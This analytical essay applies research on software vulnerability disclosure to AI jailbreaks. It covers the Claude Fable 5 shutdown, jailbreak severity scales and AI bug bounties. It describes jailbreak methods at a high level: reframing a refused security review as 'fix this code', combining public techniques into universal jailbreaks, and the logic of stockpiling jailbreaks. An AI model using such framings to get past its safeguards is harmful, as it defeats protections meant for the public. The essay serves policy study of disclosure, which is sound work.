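Paying the person who finds a flaw can keep its details private for longer. In the 2000s, companies such as iDefense and TippingPoint began buying flaws from researchers and passing them to the vendor, while protecting their own subscribers. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2012) examined two years of security alerts, which are automatic warnings of attempted attacks. Flaws disclosed through these markets were less likely to be exploited than other flaws, and attempts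 to exploit them were fewer and spread more slowly.

The evidence that markets prevent exploitation altogether is weaker than the evidence that they delay it. An earlier version of the paper, under the same title (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008), also used two years of alerts. It found that markets were associated with later exploitation and fewer alerts, but found no reduction in the likelihood that a flaw would be exploited at all. Only the later version supports the claim that markets lower the risk of exploitation.

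A market for software flaws can also leak them. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a theoretical result by Kannan and Telang that an unregulated market can do worse than coordinated disclosure. A broker that sells early warnings to subscribers benefits when everyone else stays exposed, because otherwise nobody would pay for the warnings. A vendor's own bounty avoids this problem because the buyer is the firm that can fix the flaw.

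The alert data make disclosure look more dangerous than it is. Detection systems mostly recognise known attacks, so they miss many that use a secret flaw. The studies can therefore measure the attacks that follow publication much better than the attacks that publication prevents.

### Would anyone else have found it?

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, questioned whether the search for flaws does any good. When a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw, the vendor publishes a patch, and attackers can then work out the flaw and use it on customers who haven't installed the patch. If the researcher had done nothing, perhaps nobody would have found it. The search is worthwhile only if

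p × (S + A) > A

Here p is the chance that an attacker would find the flaw independently, S is the harm from secret attacks before the vendor learns of it, and A is the harm from attacks after the flaw becomes public. If nobody reports the flaw, customers suffer both kinds of harm with probability p. If a researcher reports it, they suffer A for certain and avoid S.

Rescorla also looked for signs that programs were running out of flaws as people found them. In the public records he studied, he couldn't rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at the same rate for years. If programs have that many flaws, removing one hardly slows an attacker.

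In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) tested whether the supply of flaws runs down in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security. They traced flaws to the version of the code where each first appeared. Over seven and a half years, people found flaws that had been there from the start at a slowing rate, which is evidence that the supply does run down, at least in one carefully maintained system. However, it took more than two and a half years for people to report the first half of the original flaws they found.

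The value of p is harder to settle. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, uses a private collection of more than 200 exploits, each written while the flaw it targeted was still secret. It estimates that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws within a year and under 1% within 90 days. An exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before public disclosure.

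Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a much higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android operating system. Between 15% and 20% of the flaws had at least two independent finders within a year. For Android alone, the figure was 20% within 90 days.

Both estimates could be right about the flaws they cover. The owners of a private collection have reason to keep exploits that others are unlikely to find, which lowers the RAND figure. The other figure is higher because browsers and phones attract many bounty hunters using similar tools. Duplicate reports also come from people who chose to tell the vendor. Neither study directly measures how often attackers find flaws that researchers have already found, the rate on which Rescorla's argument depends.

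The gap is wide enough to reverse the conclusion. Suppose secret attacks would do $9 million of harm and attacks after publication would do $1 million. Reporting then costs customers $1 million for certain, while not reporting has an expected cost to them of $10 million multiplied by p.

| Chance that an attacker finds the flaw | Expected harm if the researcher stays silent | Harm if the researcher reports it | Better choice |
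|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.1m | $1m | Silence |
| 5.7% | $0.57m | $1m | Silence |
| 10% | $1m | $1m | Equal |
| 20% | $2m | $1m | Report |

The period considered matters as much as the source of the estimate. A chance of 5.7% a year, if it stayed constant, would pass 10% within two years and reach 44% in ten. Staying silent about a flaw in software that people will use for a decade is therefore the worse choice even on the lower estimate. But if only half of the people who rediscover a flaw are attackers, a 15% rediscovery rate means a p of 7.5%, and silence is again the better choice over a single year.

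*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar conclusion using a game-theory model of vendors, users and a hacker. Disclosing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only when the hacker could search for an unknown flaw with little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, the update reveals a flaw the hacker would have struggled to find. Users in the model weigh an update's protection against the trouble of installing it, and those who don't install it are the ones at risk.

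### Does a 90-day delay still make sense?

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. Since 2021, if a vendor meets that deadline, the team has generally waited another 30 days before publishing the technical details, to give customers time to install the patch. This schedule is based on the assumptions that few other people will find the flaw in the meantime and that attackers need a while to turn a patch into an attack. In 2026 some security researchers argued that AI tools had made both assumptions false.

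Their evidence about finding flaws includes Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that the security company Theori published on 29 April 2026. It let an ordinary user take full control of almost any Linux system released since 2017. The flaw went unreported for nine years, until a Theori researcher had an idea about where to look and an AI-assisted scan found it in about an hour. Around the same time, a bug hunter reported a serious payment flaw to a company and learned that ten people had already reported it in the previous six weeks or so. That is a single anecdote, but if such cases are common, rediscovery rates from 2017 are far too low.

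Attackers can also work backwards from a patch more quickly. The same bug hunter read the published fixes for React, a popular tool for building websites, and had a working exploit within 30 minutes, using AI for most of the work. Skilled people used to need days or weeks to do this. The exploit could only knock a test application offline. In a 2024 experiment, Fang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws. It exploited 87% of them with the public descriptions and 7% without. Newer models can find many more flaws unaided, so descriptions probably make less difference now.

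Another Linux flaw, Dirty Frag, shows how secrecy can break down. Hyunwoo Kim reported it at the end of April 2026, and on 7 May he and the companies that distribute Linux agreed to keep it secret for five more days. Within hours, an unrelated person published details of part of it. Kim then released everything, including a working exploit, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft saw limited attacks within 24 hours. The agreement that failed was for only five days, so although critics of the 90-day delay cite the case, it is better evidence that secrecy among many firms is fragile than that 90 days is the wrong length.

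These two developments call for different remedies. If more people can find the same flaw, vendors should have less time before publication, because the flaw does more harm while it is nominally secret. If attackers can turn a patch into an exploit within minutes, shortening that time doesn't help, because the danger starts when the patch comes out. Customers need to install patches faster, so automatic updates matter more than disclosure deadlines.

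The patch-timing example gives an idea of how much shorter the deadline should be. Suppose that AI tools quadruple the harm from secret attacks, from $4,000 to $16,000 a day. The best patch date for everyone together falls from day 45 to about day 22, but the vendor won't patch before day 30, because patching sooner would cost it more than it saves. A 22-day deadline would leave customers exposed for about a week before the patch, so the best deadline is 30 days. If AI also made patches three-quarters cheaper, the best deadline would fall to 15 days. On these numbers, the deadline should shrink considerably but not to zero, and how far depends on how cheaply vendors can write patches.

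Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, also emphasizes repair. In an article whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, she calls for faster fixes, large-scale patch coordination and sustained investment in automated repair. She wants governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to work together on disclosure instead of handling each flaw separately.

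Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post, expects the rush of new reports to subside once vendors have cleared their backlog. He argues that current tools mostly find variants of known kinds of flaw, which vendors had neglected for years because nobody had a financial reason to look for them. If he is right, short deadlines would be hardest to meet while vendors are clearing the backlog, which is also when the deadlines matter most. Copy Fail partly fits his account, because a human had the original insight and the AI tool extended it.

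The debate is hard to settle by collecting alarming cases, because AI raises two terms in Rescorla's inequality: p, which favours disclosure, and A, the harm after publication, which counts against it. If A rises from $1 million to $3 million in the earlier example, reporting is worthwhile only if p exceeds 25%, up from 10%. No study from 2026 has reliably estimated both p and A.

### What carries over to jailbreaks

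Public pressure should also speed up patches for jailbreaks, but only when the publicity hurts the developer. The developer may bear only a small share of the harm because many victims aren't its customers, and in the patch-timing example a deadline backfired when that share was 1%. A finder who threatens to publish is therefore more likely to get a quick fix from a company that has a reputation for safety to protect, or that a regulator is watching, than from one that ignores reports.

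The share-price result is a poor guide to how disclosing a jailbreak affects an AI vendor. The flaws that Telang and Wattal studied gave customers a reason to switch vendors because they put those customers at risk, whereas a jailbreak often gives customers no reason to switch.

Mitra and Ransbotham's finding that attacks come sooner after full disclosure probably applies even more strongly to jailbreaks. Using a published software flaw usually takes some programming, while using the DAN jailbreak took only copying and pasting. Peter Swire, a legal scholar, argued in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that secrecy does little to protect a defence when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from their failures and share what they learn. Jailbreakers can easily do all three. This is a reason to doubt that secrecy will last, but it doesn't make it safe to publish a working jailbreak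 before the developer has had time to respond.

Much of the harm in the software studies comes after a patch, from customers who are slow to install it. Hosted models avoid this delay. Their developers also don't have to publish the change, so attackers have no patch to analyze. Attackers can test which prompts have stopped working, but they learn less from that than they would from corrected code. A may therefore be small once a hosted model is patched. In the worked example, reducing A to $100,000 would make reporting worthwhile whenever p exceeded about 1%.

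A published jailbreak can still do harm after the developer has patched it, because it may work on other companies' models or help readers find variants that a shallow fix doesn't block. Coordinated disclosure is usually based on the idea that publication is reasonably safe once a fix exists. This idea holds least well for models with published weights, because the developer can't patch other people's copies.

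Of the evidence from software, rediscovery rates apply least well to jailbreaks. Two reports of software flaws either describe the same mistake in the code or they don't, but two jailbreaks with different wording may exploit the same weakness, and whether they count as one or two depends on how broadly the developer defines the flaw. Suppose a model has 200 jailbreaks that are equally easy to find, and an attacker needs only one. The attacker is nearly certain to find one, but the chance that it is the one a researcher has reported is only 0.5%. By the logic of the software debate, such a low rediscovery rate would make the report almost worthless. Patching only the reported jailbreak would leave 199 others, but a patch that also blocked 99 related ones would roughly double the time the attacker has to search.

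## Do AI companies gain or lose when outsiders publish jailbreaks?

A developer tends to gain from a published jailbreak when it can retrain its safeguards quickly and the jailbreak unlocks little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. It tends to lose when attackers act before the patch, or when the patch makes the product worse for ordinary users. It is hard to say how often each happens, because companies see most of the harm but publish little about it. In the best-documented loss, a jailbreak report led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks in June 2026. However, that report had not been posted publicly; Amazon had taken it to US officials.

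### What a developer stands to gain and lose

When outsiders publish jailbreaks, the developer gets testing it doesn't pay for. Anthropic's staff, outside firms and two governments spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Two days after the launch, Amazon was already telling officials about a bypass.

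A published jailbreak also gives developers free training data. The defence that Peng and colleagues tested needed only one successful example of each attack, which a post on X can supply. Without outside reports, a developer has to look for examples in its own traffic. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study and block jailbreaks, and it admits that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

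Publicity can also help a safety team get engineers' time. Anthropic puts people who report biological and chemical jailbreaks under an NDA, but after the Fable 5 episode it opened an unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks without one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure on the company, not to the size of the risk. That pressure came from a government, so the case is weak evidence that a stranger's post would have the same effect.

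However, attackers read the same posts as the developer, and the software research suggests that they start attacking sooner when the details are public. Publication can also bring bad press. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testers, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts them. A developer rushing to end the bad press may also tighten a classifier too far and block more harmless requests. Since June 2026, American developers have also had to consider the risk that a government will order a model withdrawn.

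Rivals learn from a public post too, which matters when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jailbreak works equally well on four models, and that an attacker blocked by one moves to the next. While the jailbreak is secret, the few attackers who have found it do $10,000 of harm a day. Once it is public, attackers do $100,000 of harm a day. A company that hears of it normally patches it on day 10.

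| What the finder does | Harm in a year if every company that hears of it patches | Harm in a year if one company never patches |
|---|---|---|
| Tells one company | $3.65m | $3.65m |
| Tells all four privately | $0.1m | $3.65m |
| Posts it publicly | $1m | $36.5m |

Telling only one company about a jailbreak protects that company's reputation but does nothing for the victims, because attackers can use the other three models. A public post does better if all four companies respond, but makes things ten times worse if even one ignores it. Telling all four in private is never worse than either alternative, which is the argument for the shared clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

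### How long do public jailbreaks keep working?

The answer depends on whether "jailbreak" means a particular wording or the technique behind it. A developer can block a wording within hours, but the technique will still work in other wordings.

The early evidence is mostly about the wording of prompts. CNAS takes its example of the DAN prompt from "*Do Anything Now*", a study by Shen and colleagues (2024) of jailbreak prompts in circulation. People used such prompts against models that had little protection beyond their training, so the prompts are a poor guide to systems with separate classifiers.

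Techniques last longer, at least at some companies. The UK AI Security Institute broke one leading system's biology safeguards in 10 minutes using an attack that was already public. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes 2026 tests that cover more models and more attacks. FAR.AI's researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built a tool to combine them. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models, using harmful requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in a field.

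| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert-guided search | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

All four companies could read about the same techniques, and two of them had built defences that held. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other companies' products already defend against. Publication therefore gives companies what they need to build a general fix, but some don't build one.

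Another possible explanation is that Google or SpaceXAI blocked each technique separately, but their models still failed when FAR.AI combined two or three. This is less convincing because the random search needed no human skill and still found 81 universal jailbreaks on the two models. The cost figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools, and the tests measured whether the safeguards failed, not whether the answers would have helped a real attacker. A result of zero doesn't prove that a model is secure. Days after the results came out, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

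FAR.AI gave every company the full findings before it released anything, and it removed the operational detail from the public version, so readers learn whose safeguards failed but not how to repeat the attack. This kind of disclosure helps the companies that do well and embarrasses those that do badly. If customers care, that gives companies a commercial reason to improve, which a copy-and-paste jailbreak on X doesn't. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's post about the project, developers had until then described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparison with their previous model.

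### Why attackers may keep their best jailbreaks secret

Public jailbreaks may also be weaker than the ones attackers keep private. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that anyone who uses a strong jailbreak risks exposing it, and that a jailbreak is worth more against next year's model than this year's. A patient attacker might therefore save a strong jailbreak, as intelligence agencies save secret software exploits.

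The essay puts this into a simple model. The attacker waits Δ months and then uses the jailbreak. The expected value of doing so is

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Here h is the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which there is an even chance that it has stopped working. τ is the time it takes for models' capabilities to double, and each doubling adds one unit of value for the attacker. The first factor shrinks as the attacker waits and the second grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

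Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative

The essay sets τ at 4.3 months, based on measurements by METR, which tracks the length of tasks AI models can complete. This gives the following best delays for different half-lives.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to use it | Expected value, if using it today is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Now | 1.0 |
| 6 months | In about 4 months | 1.2 |
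| 12 months | In about 13 months | 1.9 |
| 24 months | In about 30 months | 3.4 |

These results depend on h, the half-life of a secret jailbreak, which is a guess. The essay gives no data on how long secret jailbreaks last, and its claim that well-funded groups are probably stockpiling them is an opinion. New models often come with new classifiers, so in the best-defended fields the half-life could easily be too short to make waiting worthwhile.

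An attacker also has reason to hold a jailbreak back only if the developer patches the ones it sees. If a company leaves public techniques unpatched for months, an attacker can use one today and still use it next year. The argument therefore applies best to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and it is a reason to be careful with their good results, because a developer will overestimate its safeguards if it judges them by the jailbreaks people have shown it.

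Judging by the model, outside researchers also help by continuing to find and report jailbreaks, which shortens the half-life of the ones attackers have saved. Cutting that half-life from 12 months to 3 would remove almost half of a saved jailbreak's value. It would also remove the attacker's reason to wait, so the attack would come sooner but against a less capable AI model.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

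Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes Fable 5's filters as almost certainly stricter than any other leading model's.

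Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous X user well known for jailbreaks, announced there that they had "liberated" Fable 5, and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company rejected the claim. Anthropic said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, which is plausible because the system hands sensitive questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It said the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Persuading the model to keep talking after a refusal doesn't switch off the separate classifiers, and Anthropic found no sign that anyone had got past those to produce dangerous content. These findings come from Anthropic's review of its own product. The claim brought the company some unwelcome coverage, and the model stayed online.

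The report that took Fable 5 offline went to senior government officials. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, contacted them on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a bypass its researchers had found. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter himself. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model, but Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for feedback.

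On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 pm the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

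#### The government's account

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government reluctantly issued the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

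News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter gave no basis for the restrictions, though it cited laws on technology that foreign intelligence services might use. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the fullest explanation on the record before a House committee in July. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had called. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). "It was based on our evaluation of the risks." He said that CAISI, part of the department, was responsible for such assessments. He confirmed that no other agency had reviewed the order, because letters of this type don't require it.

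As a further reason, an official told Axios that the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats, because none had reached the level of Mythos.

#### Anthropic's account

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection. According to the same account, officials called at 1 pm on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat. Anthropic wrote that evening that it had seen only verbal evidence of a "narrow" jailbreak. It said the jailbreak had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that recalling models over such findings would stop every leading developer from releasing anything.

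Anthropic's longer account, on 30 June, added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says all of them could produce the same demonstration. The exploit code complicates the company's description of the behaviour as routine defensive work, because under Anthropic's published rules, Fable 5 should block the automatic writing of exploits. But if weaker models can do the same, an attacker would have gained nothing by using Fable 5.

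#### Katie Moussouris's account

Anthropic sent Amazon's report to Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the firm she runs, she writes that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. The model refused to review the code for security issues, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. The researchers then turned the output by hand into scripts that test the patches.

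Moussouris saw this as the find, fix and test work that defenders do every day. She said nobody could meaningfully remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. The letter shows what they thought of the order, but it is weak evidence about the report, which she said the others hadn't read.

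Her involvement may have made things worse for Anthropic. Kahn relates that an unnamed source told Axios that officials considered her a "radical Democrat". The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the order was based on objective security concerns. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

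#### Weighing the accounts

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic and Moussouris asked what Amazon's technique had unlocked, which was very little if their description is right. Officials seem to have asked what the safeguards were blocking, and whether a bypass within days of launch meant a worse one would follow. That worry is reasonable for a model as capable as Mythos 5, but a narrow bypass is only slight evidence that a universal one is near, and Anthropic had said at launch that it expected narrow ones.

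The technical evidence available to outsiders supports Anthropic's position on severity, although most of it comes from Anthropic or from someone the company chose. The government's case is harder to assess. Semafor's sources said officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, which would help explain their urgency. Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company, as Nolan reports.

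The accounts of whether Amodei refused to act conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic openly disagreed that the finding justified a recall, and an official confirmed that hours of talks had failed to get the model withdrawn. The accounts differ on how much the company knew about the threat when it said no.

Secrecy probably made the dispute harder to resolve. Amazon's report wasn't public, so independent researchers couldn't repeat the test on Fable 5 and on weaker models. Repeating it would have settled the main factual question in a day or two. If Moussouris described the technique correctly, publishing it would have barely helped attackers. But nobody could have known that until someone checked, so the case supports quick independent review more than posting jailbreaks on X.

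#### The return

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government had treated the earlier safeguards as inadequate in its order, but Anthropic says the government's own testers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

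Moussouris predicted that no meaningful fix was possible. She was wrong if a fix means blocking the technique, which the new classifier does, but she was right about the drawback, since it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that most of this harm falls on organisations too small to qualify for Mythos 5, and that other American developers now have a reason to over-block so that the government doesn't single them out.

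Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter (reported in Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department can reimpose the controls if the company doesn't keep these commitments.

### The severity scale that followed

In June the two sides had no shared way to rate how bad a jailbreak was, which was part of the trouble. In July Anthropic published its draft four-axis scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Anthropic intends each level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), to be several times more serious than the one below.

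Anthropic lets assessors raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had produced one exceptionally dangerous result, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous when combined with other unpatched ones.

Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity score. A technique that anyone can find online gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. But a jailbreak with no capability gain stays at CJS-0 however many people have read it. By Anthropic's description, Amazon's technique is at that level, since every model the company tested could do the same.

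That result depends on scoring only what a given technique has unlocked, a choice that suits developers. Officials were worried about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed completely. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the Amazon jailbreak was minor at most, but it also portrays Anthropic as trying to write the rules for its whole industry.

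Measuring capability gain against existing tools can also understate it when companies' models share a flaw. Suppose one jailbreak works on four equally capable models. If each company counts the other three jailbroken models as tools that attackers already have, each can score the gain as zero, even though the four models together give attackers a capability they didn't have before. The scale needs a rule for whether a rival's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool.

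Other scales treat these points differently:

- CNAS proposes that US agencies do the scoring, on universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth means whether the jailbreak survives beyond a single exchange, into long conversations or an agent's extended work. Unlocks means how dangerous the resulting content is, and diffusion how many people can get or reproduce the method.
- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has released a framework very similar to Anthropic's, with scores from 0 to 3 on each of four axes. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime.
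- 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for AI flaws, counts how many companies a technique affects. Its score out of 10 gives 25% of the weight to the share of vendors affected, 15% to the share of models, 30% to the share of subjects the technique can reach and 30% to the quality of the output.

In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with output quality of 80%, scores 6.95. If it worked on only 1 vendor and 2 models, it would score 5.2. A flaw shared across vendors and models therefore rates as more serious on 0DIN's scale, but might rate as less serious on Anthropic's.

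### Which costs can anyone count?

The Fable 5 case shows how much of the bill is hard to measure even for a company that looks.

| Effect | Countable, at least by the company | Hard or impossible to count |
|---|---|---|
| Time offline | Lost sales between 12 June and 1 July | Customers who moved to a rival and stayed there |
| Repair | Staff time and computing | What those people would have built instead |
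| Over-blocking | Harmless requests that the classifier stops | Software flaws that defenders failed to find as a result |
| Official action | Legal fees, and the staff and computing that Anthropic promised for government testing | Trust among foreign customers, and later launches that companies delay |
| Misuse | Banned accounts and traced attacks | Attacks that nobody noticed, and those the patch prevented |

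Companies also choose which measurable effects to publish figures for. In its post on the return of Fable 5, Anthropic gave a figure for the new classifier's success but described the rise in false alarms only in words. The company has a good reason to publish the success figure, since officials wanted to see it. Customers would need the false-alarm figure to judge whether the fix was worthwhile.

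Some of the losses fell on other companies. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't "quite" what the company considered optimal, Sobhan reports. The law firm Mayer Brown considers the order's legal reasoning new and potentially far-reaching. Its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the order treated using a model over the internet as an export, although three official opinions had said that remote access to software was not. If the Commerce Department applied that reasoning widely, any company selling AI tools that find vulnerabilities could face a similar order. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the original order.

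Politicians in France and Britain took the shutdown as proof that their countries depended too much on American AI. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls it can unplug it. Anthropic may lose foreign contracts over this concern for years without being able to trace any of the losses to one jailbreak report.

Telang and Wattal used share prices to estimate the average loss from a software flaw at 0.6%, but their method is hard to apply to jailbreaks. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in June 2026, and Google's share price responds to so much other news that the effect of one jailbreak would be difficult to detect. Even if Anthropic's shares had been publicly traded, an analyst would have had to separate the effects of a product launch, a public jailbreak claim, Amazon's report and a government order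 that all came within four days.

The order may also have changed what companies tell the government. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with officials about their models. Kessler, however, told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for showing models to the government before release. Both effects are plausible. A developer has more reason to let officials test a model before launch, when a jailbreak would delay the release, and less reason to tell them about a jailbreak after launch, when it could lose the product.

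## What do AI companies pay for?

AI companies mainly pay outsiders for flaws that expose private data or let an attacker take over an account or make an AI agent act against its user. They seldom pay for jailbreaks. The main exceptions are OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay only approved testers, and only for universal jailbreaks that get dangerous answers about biology. The table gives the top reward for the flaws in each row, but a valid report can earn far less.

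| Kind of flaw | Company | What the reward covers | Top reward | Who may enter | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | OpenAI | Flaws in ChatGPT, Codex and the API | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone | November 2026 |
| Security | Meta | Access to private user content | $130,000 | Anyone | Undated |
| Security and abuse | Google | Attacks through AI products that change a victim's account or steal data | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Anyone | October 2025 |
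| Agents and abuse | OpenAI | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, evasion of bans | $7,500 | Anyone | March 2026 |
| Universal jailbreaks | OpenAI | Biology | $50,000 | Approved applicants under an NDA | July 2026 |
| Universal jailbreaks | Anthropic | Biology | $35,000 | Approved applicants under an NDA | March 2026 |

### Security flaws

OpenAI raised its security rewards on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, a critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. OpenAI had already announced the $100,000 maximum in March 2025, in *Security on the path to AGI*, raising it from $20,000. The November change mostly helps people who find less exceptional flaws, because the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more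 than quadrupled on average.

The $172,000 figure comes from multiplying bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a multiplier of 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The published total implies another 1.15 for a researcher in the top loyalty tier:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* points out that the $172,000 reward is OpenAI's example, not a sum it has paid. In another of OpenAI's examples, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577, which is the $30,000 base with the same three bonuses.

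Maximum payouts can be a poor guide to what a finder receives. Before the increase, a firm called Parameter Labs got $5,000 for a flaw that let it read private chats, although Punto Informatico cites that kind of flaw as an example of what could earn up to $100,000.

Google started a separate reward programme for its AI products in October 2025. It pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that bonuses can bring the maximum to $30,000. Google also pays for attacks that steal its models' parameters.

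Meta's *Payout guidelines* offer up to $130,000 for access to private user content, in what appears to be the category for AI products. The same category offers up to $20,000 for making a product take dangerous actions or change sensitive data, and up to $5,000 for "prompt smuggling", which is probably a form of prompt injection. Meta offers up to $300,000 for some other security flaws, such as remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own code on someone else's machine.

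### Hijacked agents and other abuse

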